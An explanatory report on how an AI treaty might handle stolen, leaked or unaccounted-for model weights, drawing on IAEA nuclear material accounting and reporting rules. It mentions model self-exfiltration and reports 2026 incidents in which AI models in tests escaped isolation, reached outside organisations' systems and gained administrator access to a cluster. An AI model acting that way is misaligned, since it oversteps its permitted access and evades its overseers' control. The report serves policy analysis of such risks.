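# Reporting stolen or leaked AI model weights: the comparison with nuclear material unaccounted for

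## What are stolen, leaked and unaccounted-for model weights?

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. A developer produces them by training the model, which means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers until the model predicts its training data well, and then saves them in a set of files. Anyone who has the files can run and alter the model. Most developers of the strongest models therefore keep the weights secret and let customers use the model only over the internet, through servers the developer controls. Others publish their weights for anyone to download, so those weights cannot be stolen.

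No international agreement covers states' most advanced AI models. Under such an agreement, a state would register certain weights with an international agency, and these would become its declared weights. The agreement would need a rule for cases where someone steals or leaks them, or where a copy turns up that nobody can explain. Nuclear law has had rules of this kind for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares a state's records with what inspectors measure and calls the difference material unaccounted for, and treaties oblige states to report losses and thefts. But a thief can steal weights by copying them, which leaves the original file in place, whereas stolen plutonium is missing from the store.

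### What a holder of the file can do

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, is the standard work on protecting weights. RAND puts the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, at terabytes in size. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes, which fit on a portable drive and take about four and a half hours to send at one gigabit per second. Engineers can also shrink the file to a quarter of its size, with a modest loss of quality, by rounding the numbers more coarsely (quantisation). RAND still says the size helps defenders, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or block than a small one.

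The know-how behind a model is much harder to guard than its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that techniques and design knowledge generally cannot be isolated as a single digital artefact, and that some can be passed on in a brief conversation. Keeping accounts of weights can be proposed only because they exist as a file.

According to RAND, a thief needs two more things to use a stolen model. One is the computing power to run it, which RAND estimated in 2024 to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The other is the architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, which a skilled thief might infer from the weights. The thief avoids the data collection, the research and the cost of training, which was reportedly 78 million dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

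A thief can also run the model without the developer's supervision. Many of the safeguards on a commercial model are separate software on the developer's servers, such as classifiers that screen requests and answers for signs of misuse, and copying the weights does not copy that software. The developer trains the model itself to refuse certain requests, but anyone who has the weights can train it to stop refusing.

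### Why adapting a finished model can fall below a compute threshold

Further training of a finished model is called fine-tuning. It is cheap for a plain reason: the expensive part, learning language, facts and reasoning from trillions of tokens, is already stored in the weights, and the new training only has to shift them. A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

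where N is the number of weights that the model uses on each token and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Fine-tuning leaves N alone and cuts D.

Training a hypothetical model with 500 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text would take about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Training the finished model further on two billion tokens, a large specialised collection, would take about 6 × 10²¹, or one part in 7,500. Developers now also use long runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success. Adapting a model that way could take a much larger fraction of the original computation.

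A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Training the invented model took 4.5 times that amount, but the adaptation run alone took less than 1/1,600 of the threshold, so an inspector who watches only for large training runs would miss the adaptation run.

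Lawmakers can close the gap in law by adding the computation used to train the original model to that used for any model derived from it, and the AI Act's threshold applies to cumulative computation. This works as long as the regulator knows which model was the original. A state that secretly adapts a model for military use has good reason not to disclose that.

### Five events, and one that only looks similar

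Secret weights can end up in the wrong place in at least five ways.

1. An outsider steals them. This may be a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service, and the break-in need not be digital: RAND's catalogue of 38 routes to the weights runs from unpatched software to armed break-in and military takeover.
2. An insider steals them: an employee, or a contractor with access. The experts whom RAND interviewed broadly agreed that this is a significant risk. The border with outside theft is thin, since a foreign service can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own candidate hired.
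3. Someone leaks them, by mistake (a storage server open to the internet) or on purpose. After a public leak the number of holders is unknown and can only grow.
4. Someone or something copies them and nobody can say who, or why. The records show an outgoing transfer without an owner, or investigators find a copy that no record mentions. This is the closest relative of nuclear material unaccounted for.
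5. The model copies its own weights to a machine outside the developer's control. Researchers call this self-exfiltration, and here there may be no human culprit at all.

The list sorts events by who moved the file and why, which a developer usually doesn't know on the first day. An event is often called unexplained copying only because no one has investigated it yet. A week later, the developer may find that it was a theft, or a backup an engineer had forgotten. If a treaty required states to name the cause in their first report, they would have to guess.

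In distillation, a developer puts a great many questions to another company's model and trains a new model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to US agencies, six China-based firms did this on a large scale to leading American models. RAND includes distillation among its 38 routes because it was concerned with mimicry of a model as well as theft. For accounting purposes, distillation belongs in a separate category because it neither moves nor copies the original file. It produces a different model with its own weights, which takes computation to train.

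### What has happened so far

By 2024, RAND knew of one clear case and one arguable case in which the weights of a leading model had leaked permanently. The clear case is LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta offered in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, after which Meta could not recall the files.

The arguable case is a model from the French company Mistral that appeared on a public hosting site in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access had leaked it, and that it was a quantised and watermarked copy of an older model. Both leaks came from people on the edge of the group authorised to hold the weights, and neither required a break-in. The numbers in the Mistral file also differed from those in the full-precision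 version, which makes it harder to recognise stolen weights by comparing files.

As of early December 2026, no developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and such intruders mostly go undiscovered for years. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore about what one would expect whether there had been no thefts or a few skilled ones.

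In July 2026 two companies disclosed incidents that many people interpreted as models getting loose. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) used the word "escape" in the headline of *AISN #78*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. That word doesn't distinguish between a model acting on distant computers and its weights being moved. A model can do the first while its weights stay where they are, so an accounting system needs to establish whether the file itself moved.

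During tests of hacking skill, three Claude models reached the internet and got into the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that Claude did not exfiltrate itself in any of these cases, and that the tests ran on infrastructure with no access to the company's sensitive internal systems.

OpenAI's case is less clear. Its models escaped an isolated test environment, entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI (2026) reported that it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says the events did not affect customer data or the company's products, but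 it does not say whether any weights left the company.

Outside reviewers cannot settle whether any weights left OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) studied how the models behaved and, by agreement, did not cover the extent of the security compromise. Most likely no weights left, since a company that had found otherwise would have had strong reasons to disclose it. But the public can only infer this from OpenAI's silence, whereas Anthropic gave a plain denial. A treaty could at least require companies to state plainly whether any weights had left.

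### Which attackers the defences stop

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. Each class can do everything the classes below it can. RAND also defined five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). A system is at a given level if it is secure against the corresponding class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
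| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, chiefly state agencies |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard from May 2026, describes the opponents at the top level, level 5, as having state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. A speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, said that level 5 is for those who are the priority target of a nation state.

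The scale is based more on judgement than on measurement. RAND asked 32 experts how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed by each route, and used a rough midpoint of their answers. The experts mostly agreed about the weaker attackers but disagreed much more about states. By their estimates, eight of the 38 routes are probably closed to the three lower classes of attacker but open to at least one of the two upper classes, so a company that is well defended against criminals still has gaps that a state can use.

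The laboratories say little that would let an outsider place their current security on this scale. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, aimed to stop most criminal groups and ordinary insiders but excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, which sounds much like level 3. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in August, gives no RAND level. The measures it lists are fewer staff and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and computing clusters that block all outgoing traffic by default. The company also concedes that by April its exposure had been growing faster than its defences, and that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. OpenAI also promised tighter control of access to weights, without giving a level.

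The scale has a limitation for treaty use. As RAND noted, most of its analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign state working in secret. A company will find its weights much harder to protect if its own government uses its powers against domestic firms. Under an agreement, that government would also declare the weights and report their loss, and it might be able to get a copy by asking the company instead of breaking in.

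### What a state should have to report

A state can report only what it knows, and the incidents of July 2026 suggest that it may learn of an incident long after it happens. Anthropic found its three cases on 24 July by searching the records of 141,006 test runs, and the earliest dated from April. Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and it was still trying to reach the third. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw models reaching the internet against the rules, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not understand what had been happening. Both delays could have happened without bad faith. A duty to report within hours has little effect unless it specifies whose knowledge starts the reporting period and whether a suspicion is enough.

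A report of theft could also be false. A state that has secretly given a copy of a model to its own weapons laboratory could claim that spies stole it, and could even stage the theft. An inspector can find the same evidence whether or not the claim is true, because the declared file is still in place and intact. What should a state have to report when it loses control of declared weights, and what would give others grounds to believe it?

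## How do nuclear inspectors find out that material is missing?

If a thief or the state itself has taken plutonium from a plant, the measured amount should be less than the amount in the records. But the two amounts also differ when nothing has been taken. At plants that process tonnes of plutonium as liquid and powder, small measurement errors can add up to enough material for several bombs.

The plant's operator does most of the measuring. The state passes the results to the IAEA, whose inspectors check the records and take their own measurements. The IAEA (2022) describes the method in its *Safeguards Glossary*, which has no legal force but takes many of its definitions from the agency's model agreement with states. For a state that has placed all its peaceful nuclear material under safeguards, diversion means removing material from peaceful activities for use in weapons or "for purposes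 unknown". Missing material therefore falls within the agency's remit even if inspectors have not found a weapons programme.

### Closing the balance

Operators account for nuclear material by material balance area, a space in which they can measure both the material that crosses its boundary and the material inside. Most facilities form a single area, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), while large reprocessing and manufacturing plants often need several. The state must report material that crosses an area's boundary, but not material that moves within it.

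The accounts run from one stocktaking to the next, typically a year apart. At each stocktaking the operator establishes the physical inventory, which is the sum of the measured or estimated quantities of every batch in the area. Until the next one, the operator records every increase, such as a delivery, and every decrease, such as a shipment or a drum of waste. The opening stock plus the increases minus the decreases gives the book inventory, the amount that should be there. The operator then measures the stock again and subtracts the result from the book inventory. What remains is the material unaccounted for:

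MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning, X is the sum of the increases, Y is the sum of the decreases and PE is the physical inventory at the end. If MUF is positive, material seems to be missing, and if it is negative, the plant seems to have gained some.

Take a hypothetical reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. It starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg in the fuel, ships out 7,900 kg and measures 560 kg at the end. The books put 600 kg in the plant, so

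MUF = 500 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 560 = 40 kg

The IAEA compares such gaps with the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. Both figures allow for material lost in processing while making a bomb. By this measure, the plant's shortfall is enough for five bombs.

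Critics think the yardstick is too generous. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a designer with little technical capability needs about 6 kg of weapon-grade plutonium for a 20-kiloton bomb, and one with high capability needs about 3 kg. If the lower figure is right, 40 kg is enough for 13 such bombs.

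### Why 40 missing kilograms prove nothing

An ordinary instrument fault would produce the same gap. Suppose the instruments that measure outgoing plutonium read half a per cent low. The operator records 7,900 kg of shipments, but about 7,940 kg has actually left, and the missing 40 kg is in the customer's store. Averaging repeated measurements reduces random errors, which scatter in both directions, but not a systematic error like this one, which shifts every reading the same way.

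Some plutonium also stays in pipes, filters and equipment after shutdown. The operator has to estimate the amount, called hold-up, from models that are less accurate than ordinary measurements. Workers may not recover material plated onto the walls of fixed pipes until they dismantle the plant, which could be decades later.

Statisticians combine these errors into one figure, sigma-MUF, the standard deviation of MUF. The IAEA gives expected values for different kinds of plant, as a share of the material: 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel, 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for a separate waste store. One per cent of the 8,000 kg that went through the hypothetical plant is 80 kg, so the 40 kg gap is half a standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve, a plant that had lost nothing would still show a gap of 40 kg or more in about three years out of ten.

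To decide whether a gap is too large to be explained by measurement error, inspectors start from the hypothesis that nothing is missing and reject it only if MUF exceeds a threshold. If they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing is missing, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above zero, or about 132 kg.

A diverter who takes exactly 132 kg has an even chance of escaping, since the errors are as likely to pull the measured gap below the threshold as to push it above. For a 95% chance of detection the true loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger. The two margins add up to about 3.3 sigma:

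(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

That is almost 33 significant quantities. For smaller losses the same test performs like this:

| Plutonium taken in the year | Chance that the test raises an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg | 6% |
| 40 kg | 13% |
| 132 kg | 50% |
| 263 kg | 95% |

Taking one bomb's worth of material would hardly raise a state's chance of triggering an alarm. Inspectors could lower the alarm threshold, but that would cause more false alarms, and the IAEA would rather miss more losses. It gives 1% as an example of a suitable false-alarm rate, which would raise the loss needed for a 95% chance of detection to about 318 kg.

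These figures depend on the 1% measurement uncertainty. The IAEA drew up its expected values in the 1970s from operating experience, and a plant with better instruments can achieve lower uncertainty. Halving the uncertainty would reduce the smallest loss that the test can reliably detect to 132 kg, which is still 16 significant quantities. Material accounting detects losses reasonably well at small plants but poorly at very large ones. At 1% uncertainty, a plant could handle no more than about 240 kg of plutonium a year if the test were to detect an 8 kg loss with the same probability.

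Specialists have argued about this for decades. In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked in a paper whether safeguards at such plants were effective. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* calls his paper seminal and urges the IAEA to improve basic accounting at declared plants before it relies too heavily on integrated safeguards. Under that approach, the agency may inspect some facilities less intensively once it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. This makes sense for material that still needs a large hidden plant to become usable in a weapon, but less so for separated plutonium, which needs much less processing.

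### Why a yearly balance is too slow

The IAEA distinguishes between abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity of nuclear material in a single action, and protracted diversion, in which it takes many small amounts that add up to a significant quantity between stocktakings.

Abrupt diversion is a race. The agency estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a bomb, assuming that it has already built the workshops and tested the process:

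| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds, such as oxide | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months |

The operator closes the balance once a year, and the state may report it up to 30 days later. That would be far too late for the materials at the top of the table, so the IAEA has a timeliness goal as well as a quantity goal. Its inspectors return between stocktakings, on visits timed around the conversion times. At some plants with a large flow of material, the operator also gives the agency detailed figures in near real time, so that inspectors can draw up balances more often.

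To detect protracted diversion, in which material is removed gradually, inspectors add up MUF over several years and check whether it drifts in one direction. If a state took 40 kg from the hypothetical plant every year and each year's errors were independent, the total loss would grow in proportion to the number of years, while the uncertainty would grow only with its square root. Even so, the test would need about 11 years to have an even chance of raising an alarm, and about 43 years to have a 95% chance. Real errors are not fully independent, and an instrument that reads low every year produces the same steady drift as diversion.

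Because the arithmetic is this weak, inspectors also monitor the material directly. They seal containers and doors and install cameras and radiation detectors. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container or door, though it doesn't keep them out. More elaborate seals contain a battery-powered circuit that monitors a loop of, for example, fibre-optic cable and logs each opening. Detectors at a gateway can register plutonium passing through. If the seals are intact and the cameras show nothing unusual, inspectors can rely on their last measurement of the contents without repeating it.

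Evidence from seals and cameras can be ambiguous. A broken seal may be the result of theft or a forklift accident, and the IAEA accepts that such a sign does not by itself show that material is missing. Inspectors have to measure the material again to find out. This is manageable for one sealed drum, but for a whole processing area the measurement again has an uncertainty of 80 kg.

### Material that can be counted

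Much nuclear material doesn't pose this problem, because it comes in units that inspectors can tell apart, such as numbered drums or fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that go into a reactor. The IAEA calls this item form. Liquids, gases and powders are bulk material, as are large numbers of small pellets without individual numbers. Most reactors and fuel stores are item facilities, while enrichment, reprocessing and fuel fabrication plants handle material in bulk.

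At an item facility, the operator takes stock mostly by counting. If the books list 200 fuel assemblies and there are 199 in the pool, measurement error can't explain the missing one. MUF for items should be zero, and the IAEA treats any other figure as a sign of a problem that someone should investigate, even though the cause may well be innocent, such as a clerk entering a shipment twice.

Inspectors count items and also check that they are real, since a diverter can replace a fuel assembly with a dummy. They read identification numbers, look for signs of tampering and test whether an item gives off the expected radiation. Used fuel glows faintly blue under water, and inspectors can distinguish it from objects that are not fuel by using a special viewer held above the pool. A state could also borrow an assembly from another reactor for the day of the inspection, so the agency sometimes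 inspects several sites at once.

A gap at an item facility needs an explanation, but a gap of the same size at a bulk plant may not. A state that wants to divert material has to hide the loss differently at each kind of plant.

### How a state could hide a diversion

A state may not need to lie to divert material from a bulk plant. In what the IAEA calls diversion into MUF, the state removes material and lets the loss appear in the balance. The hypothetical plant's records would accurately show 600 kg in the books, 560 kg in the physical inventory and 40 kg unaccounted for. The state counts on sigma-MUF being large enough to make the gap look normal, which is more likely if the plant has poor instruments or large stocks of badly measured scrap.

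A state can use a similar trick when material is shipped between two plants. The receiving plant records a delivery at the shipper's stated weight, then measures it. If a drum listed at 100 kg measures 95 kg, the receiver records a shipper/receiver difference of 5 kg. Measurements from two laboratories with different instruments often differ slightly, so a state that controls both plants can take material in transit and blame the instruments. Inspectors compare each difference with the expected measurement uncertainty. They also add up the differences over time, because a run of small losses on one route is harder to explain as measurement error than a single loss.

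A bolder method is to falsify the records. Suppose the state has removed 40 kg but the operator's list still shows 600 kg at the end of the year. The declared stock matches the books, so the operator reports a MUF of zero. Inspectors can catch this only by measuring containers themselves and comparing the results with the list. The IAEA projects the differences found in a sample onto the whole stock and calls the result the D statistic, so this kind of falsification is called diversion into D. With enough measurements of their own, inspectors can also calculate MUF without relying on the operator's figures. Here they would get about 40 kg instead of zero.

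The size of the sample follows from a short formula. With N containers, of which d are empty or nearly so, the number that inspectors have to measure is about

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

where β is the chance of missing every bad one that they are willing to accept. Suppose that the 600 kg on the list is supposed to be in 300 containers of 2 kg each. If the state has emptied four of them to get 8 kg, inspectors must measure 132 containers for a 90% chance of including at least one of the four. If it has emptied twenty to get 40 kg, 33 will do. The formula assumes that an inspector who measures an empty container will notice.

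A careful diverter would therefore take a little from every container. Any sample would then include altered containers, but each shortfall would be small enough to pass for measurement error. Falsifying records still carries a risk that diversion into MUF does not, because one accurate measurement can show that a container holds less than declared.

The operator can also falsify the flows. Overstating a shipment or a discard makes Y too large, and understating a delivery makes X too small. Either entry lowers the book inventory to match the material that is left. The IAEA uses the term "MUF tuners" for entries that someone can use this way if nobody verifies them. Its examples include measured discards, transfers to waste, losses through nuclear reactions and later corrections to the accounts.

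### The entry for theft

The accounts also have a line for stolen material. A state can report a decrease as "other loss" (code LA), which the IAEA defines with two examples, accidental loss and theft. Accidental loss means that an operational accident has made the material irretrievable. Once the state enters a loss under this code, the amount is part of Y, just as if the plant had shipped the material to a customer.

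In the hypothetical plant, the state reports that thieves took 40 kg. The decreases rise from 7,900 to 7,940 kg, and the balance becomes

MUF = 500 + 8,000 − 7,940 − 560 = 0

Recording stolen plutonium as "other loss" (LA) is correct if the theft was real. If the state took the plutonium itself, the entry is a falsified decrease, but the sum is the same. The IAEA's examples of MUF tuners do not include "other loss", but a false LA entry has the same effect.

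The state has announced that the plutonium is gone, but the false claim hides who has it and leaves no unexplained gap that would make inspectors ask. Measuring the containers would not expose the claim either, because inspectors would find the 560 kg that the plant declares.

Other decreases in inventory are easier to verify than a theft because inspectors have something to check them against. The IAEA matches a reported shipment with the receiver's report. Inspectors can measure a drum of waste, and they can compare a loss through nuclear reactions with the power the reactor produced. When material is stolen, no receiver will confirm its arrival. Unless somebody recovers it, the evidence for the reported theft consists of traces of the break-in, such as a cut seal or camera footage, and the state's own account.

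Britain defines the category more narrowly. *The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019 (2019)* reserve code LA for accidents, require a special report whenever an operator uses it, and contain no separate code for theft. They also provide a code, MF, for material unaccounted for. Entering a missing 40 kg under either code brings the books into line with the stock. But under MF the 40 kg stays on record as unexplained, so inspectors can add it to the gaps from other years, whereas under LA it has an explanation and is left out of that total.

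A state that had diverted 40 kg from the large bulk plant would be foolish to report a theft. The gap is well within the measurement error, and a report would bring investigators to a plant that nobody suspected. A false claim of theft becomes useful when measurement error cannot explain the loss, either because the gap at a bulk plant is above the threshold or because a numbered item is missing from a store. The state must then give some explanation, and the accounting rules already recognise theft as one. Inspectors who doubt it have to look outside the accounts, starting with what the state reported when it said the material was lost.

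## What must a state report when nuclear material is lost, and what if it is not believed?

A state that loses plutonium must send the IAEA a special report under its safeguards agreement and warn other states under the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM). It can also enter the case in an IAEA database that states may choose to join. None of these steps requires the state to prove what happened. Proof becomes an issue later, before the IAEA's Board of Governors, the 35 states that decide whether a country has broken its agreement.

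### The special report

The first duty comes from the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, a document from 1972 with the reference number INFCIRC/153. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) sign an agreement based on it. Under paragraph 68, a state must send the IAEA a special report "without delay" in two situations:

- An unusual incident leads the state to believe that there is, or may have been, a loss of nuclear material above a certain limit. The state and the agency agree the limit beforehand in a separate technical document.
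- The containment, meaning the walls, containers and seals around the material, has changed unexpectedly, so that someone could now remove material without permission.

A state must therefore report even a suspected loss. In the second situation, this applies even if nothing is missing, for example if a store has a hole in its wall but every drum is still there. The state must report a possible loss even if it doesn't know the cause, and whether it suspects theft, a leak or a clerk's mistake.

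The report contains more than the "other loss" entry in the accounts, which gives only an amount. The IAEA can ask the state to explain or add to the report, and paragraph 73 allows a special inspection, outside the routine schedule, to verify it. A state that falsely reports a theft therefore gives inspectors a reason to come. But inspectors need the state's cooperation to get in, and North Korea refused a special inspection after they did not believe its 1992 declaration.

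The duty to report under paragraph 68 depends on what the state believes, but the first person to notice a loss usually works at a plant, so national law has to require plants to tell the state. In the United States, *Special reports* (2018), a federal regulation (10 CFR 75.36), requires a plant to telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) "immediately" if there is a loss above the limit in its licence, or if containment has changed so much that unauthorised removal has become possible. The licence can add other conditions that require a call.

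The American rule differs from the model agreement in two ways. First, it covers losses but omits the wording about losses that may have happened, so a plant manager who only suspects a loss would have to rely on the containment trigger or a licence condition. Second, it covers few plants. The United States has nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards only at some facilities, so the rule applies to companies that have been notified by the NRC that their facility is subject to those safeguards. It also applies to holders of material under a separate agreement for US territories in the Caribbean, who must report a loss of any size.

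### Warning other states

Article 5 of the CPPNM requires a state to take appropriate steps to inform other states "as soon as possible" of any theft, robbery or other unlawful taking of nuclear material, or of a credible threat of one. It must inform the states that "appear to it to be concerned" and, where appropriate, the IAEA. Both the 1980 convention and its 2005 amendment, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), contain this duty.

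The state that lost the material decides which other states are concerned. If thieves take plutonium near a border, the neighbouring state is an obvious one to tell. If nobody knows where the thieves went, the state could justify telling as few as two governments or as many as fifty.

If a store is one drum short and nobody knows why, the state must send the IAEA a special report, provided the missing amount is above the limit. But it has no clear duty under Article 5 of the convention until it has reason to think that somebody took the drum or threatened to.

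Several other clauses limit what the rest of the world learns:

- A state need not give information that its own law forbids it to share, or that would endanger its security or the protection of nuclear material.
- Other states must help to recover stolen material, but only if a state asks them to. A government that would rather not have foreign investigators can simply not ask.
- If the suspect and the material both stay in the country where the theft happened, the convention doesn't require the state to share information about the criminal proceedings.

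Each clause has an ordinary justification, since no government wants to publish the weak points of its stores. But a state that had staged a theft could use all three to conceal it without breaking the convention. If another state disputed its conduct, the convention provides for negotiation, then arbitration or referral to the International Court of Justice, though a state can opt out of arbitration and the court when it joins.

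### A database that states may use

The third channel is the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database. Participating states report cases in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside official control, including theft, loss, smuggling and illegal possession. By the end of 2025, the database listed 4,626 incidents, of which 730, or about 16%, were thefts or attempted thefts.

It is hard to tell from these figures how often bomb material goes missing. The database also covers radioactive sources used in hospitals and industry, and a gauge stolen from a building site counts as one theft, just as a drum of plutonium would. Because reporting is voluntary, a country with many entries may have poor security or may just be more honest than its neighbours. The total also doesn't show how many of the 730 reports were true, since it relies on what states chose to report.

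| | Special report | CPPNM, Article 5 | Trafficking database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Actual or possible loss above an agreed limit, or a change in containment that makes removal possible | Theft, robbery or other unlawful taking, or a credible threat of one | Material outside official control for any reason |
| Deadline | Without delay | As soon as possible | None that binds |
| Recipient | The IAEA | States that seem to be concerned, and the IAEA where appropriate | The IAEA, which shares reports with participating states |
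| Legal force | Binding, and the Board can act on a breach | Binding, with exceptions for national law and security | Voluntary |

Neither treaty duty sets a deadline in hours. That gives an honest state time to find out what happened, but it makes a late report hard to punish, because the state can always say it needed to be sure.

### Material in military hands

The amended CPPNM does not apply to nuclear material "used or retained for military purposes", or to a facility that contains such material. The original convention also covered only material in peaceful use, so the amendment spelled out an existing limit. In the new preamble, the parties say that a state with military material is responsible for protecting it, and that such material receives stringent protection.

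The exclusion covers warheads, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium in weapons programmes, and the fuel of nuclear submarines. If a thief took plutonium metal from a weapons laboratory, Article 5 would not oblige the government to tell anyone, even though metal is the form a bomb-maker can use soonest.

Countries without nuclear weapons can also have nuclear material outside the standard safeguards procedures. *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson 2022), a paper for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, describes how paragraph 14 of the model agreement lets a state withdraw material from these procedures for a permitted military use, such as submarine propulsion. The state must inform the IAEA and arrange for normal safeguards to resume afterwards. During that use, the material is also outside the CPPNM, and what the state must report about a loss depends on the arrangement it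 made.

An agreement on AI models that copied this exclusion would not require a state to report the theft of any copy it held for military use.

### What the Board needs to establish

If the inspectors don't believe the state's special report, they report to the IAEA's Director General, who passes the matter to the Board. Under Article XII.C of the agency's Statute, the Board must call on the state to remedy any non-compliance it finds, and must report the non-compliance to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.

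Proving that a state has put missing plutonium into a bomb is nearly impossible, because inspectors are unlikely to find the bomb. The negotiators of the model agreement knew this, which is why diversion also covers removal "for purposes unknown". Carlson reads this phrase to mean that the IAEA does not have to meet an unrealistic standard of proof.

He doesn't think they let the Board treat every unexplained case as proof of diversion. The usual standard in international fact-finding is the balance of probabilities, so the Board would need enough evidence to conclude that diversion is more likely than not. If the state offers a reasonable explanation, the agency has to investigate it seriously before the Board reaches that conclusion.

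Under paragraph 18, the Board can call on a state to take a step, such as opening a building, if this is "essential and urgent" for verifying that it has not diverted material. Under paragraph 19, the Board can report under Article XII.C if the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board must first consider how much assurance the existing safeguards provide and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

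Paragraph 19 sets a different test from the balance of probabilities. In the case of the hypothetical plant that reports the theft of 40 kg of plutonium, suppose the Board puts the chance that the state took it at 30%. On the balance of probabilities, the Board can't find that the state diverted the plutonium, because theft is more likely. But the agency also can't verify that there was no diversion, because the plutonium is gone. The wording of paragraph 19 alone would therefore allow the Board to report the state to the Security Council, even if it put the chance at 5%.

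That would be harsh on a state that really had been robbed. Its main protection is the Board's duty to hear it out, and according to Carlson the negotiators also wanted to shield states from reports over trivial matters. A robbed state can open the plant, hand over camera footage and let inspectors question the guards. Refusing all of this makes a state look worse, and the negotiating history records that a state that doesn't use its opportunity to be heard gives the Board a further ground to act.

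Refusal makes the Board's decision easier. If a state blocks a special inspection or ignores a call under paragraph 18, Carlson regards that as a fundamental breach in itself, and the Board doesn't need to decide whether any material went to weapons. He allows for genuine difficulties, such as a serious safety problem at a site. The state and the agency must then promptly agree on another way to do what was asked, and the state counts as refusing if it doesn't try in good faith to find one.

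Iran's permanent mission to the IAEA rejected so low a bar in its *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General*, arguing that the absence of any evidence of military diversion "reaffirms the peaceful nature" of Iran's programme. Under paragraph 19, the agency's inability to verify counts against the state. Iran's argument reverses that rule and would also reward a state for keeping inspectors away from the evidence.

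The rules leave room for argument about what counts as non-compliance. Carlson reserves the word for a material breach, one that undermines the purpose of the agreement. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* notes that states have never agreed on a definition, and that the IAEA's 2022 glossary uses the term for any violation of a safeguards agreement. Under the glossary's wording, a late special report would be non-compliance.

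### Two states that the Board did not find in non-compliance

Up to 2022 the IAEA had reported six states for non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. In two other cases, South Korea in 2004 and Egypt between 2005 and 2008, its Board considered serious breaches but did not find non-compliance.

Both states had failed to declare nuclear material or activities. South Korean scientists, for instance, had used lasers to enrich about a fifth of a gram of uranium. That is a tiny fraction of a significant quantity, but a weapons programme could use the technique.

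Carlson starts from a presumption against a state that has failed to declare an experiment. The experiment may be part of a plan to divert nuclear material, so the state has to satisfy the agency that it is not. Inspectors then look at the kind and amount of material, whether it would fit a plausible route to a bomb, and any signs of weapons research. Poor training, misunderstandings and a regulator without real independence can also explain a failure to declare, and Carlson found all of these problems in South Korea and Egypt. They would not explain a hidden enrichment plant, because a state would not leave one undeclared by accident.

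The two cases suggest that a state can break the rules, give an embarrassing but checkable explanation, and avoid a referral. They are less reassuring for a state that reports a theft, because its explanation is harder to check. After an undeclared experiment, inspectors can examine the samples and equipment and question the scientists, and the amounts in these two cases were small enough to make an innocent explanation plausible. After a theft of 40 kg of plutonium, the most important evidence is the plutonium itself, which the state cannot show inspectors because the thief has it.

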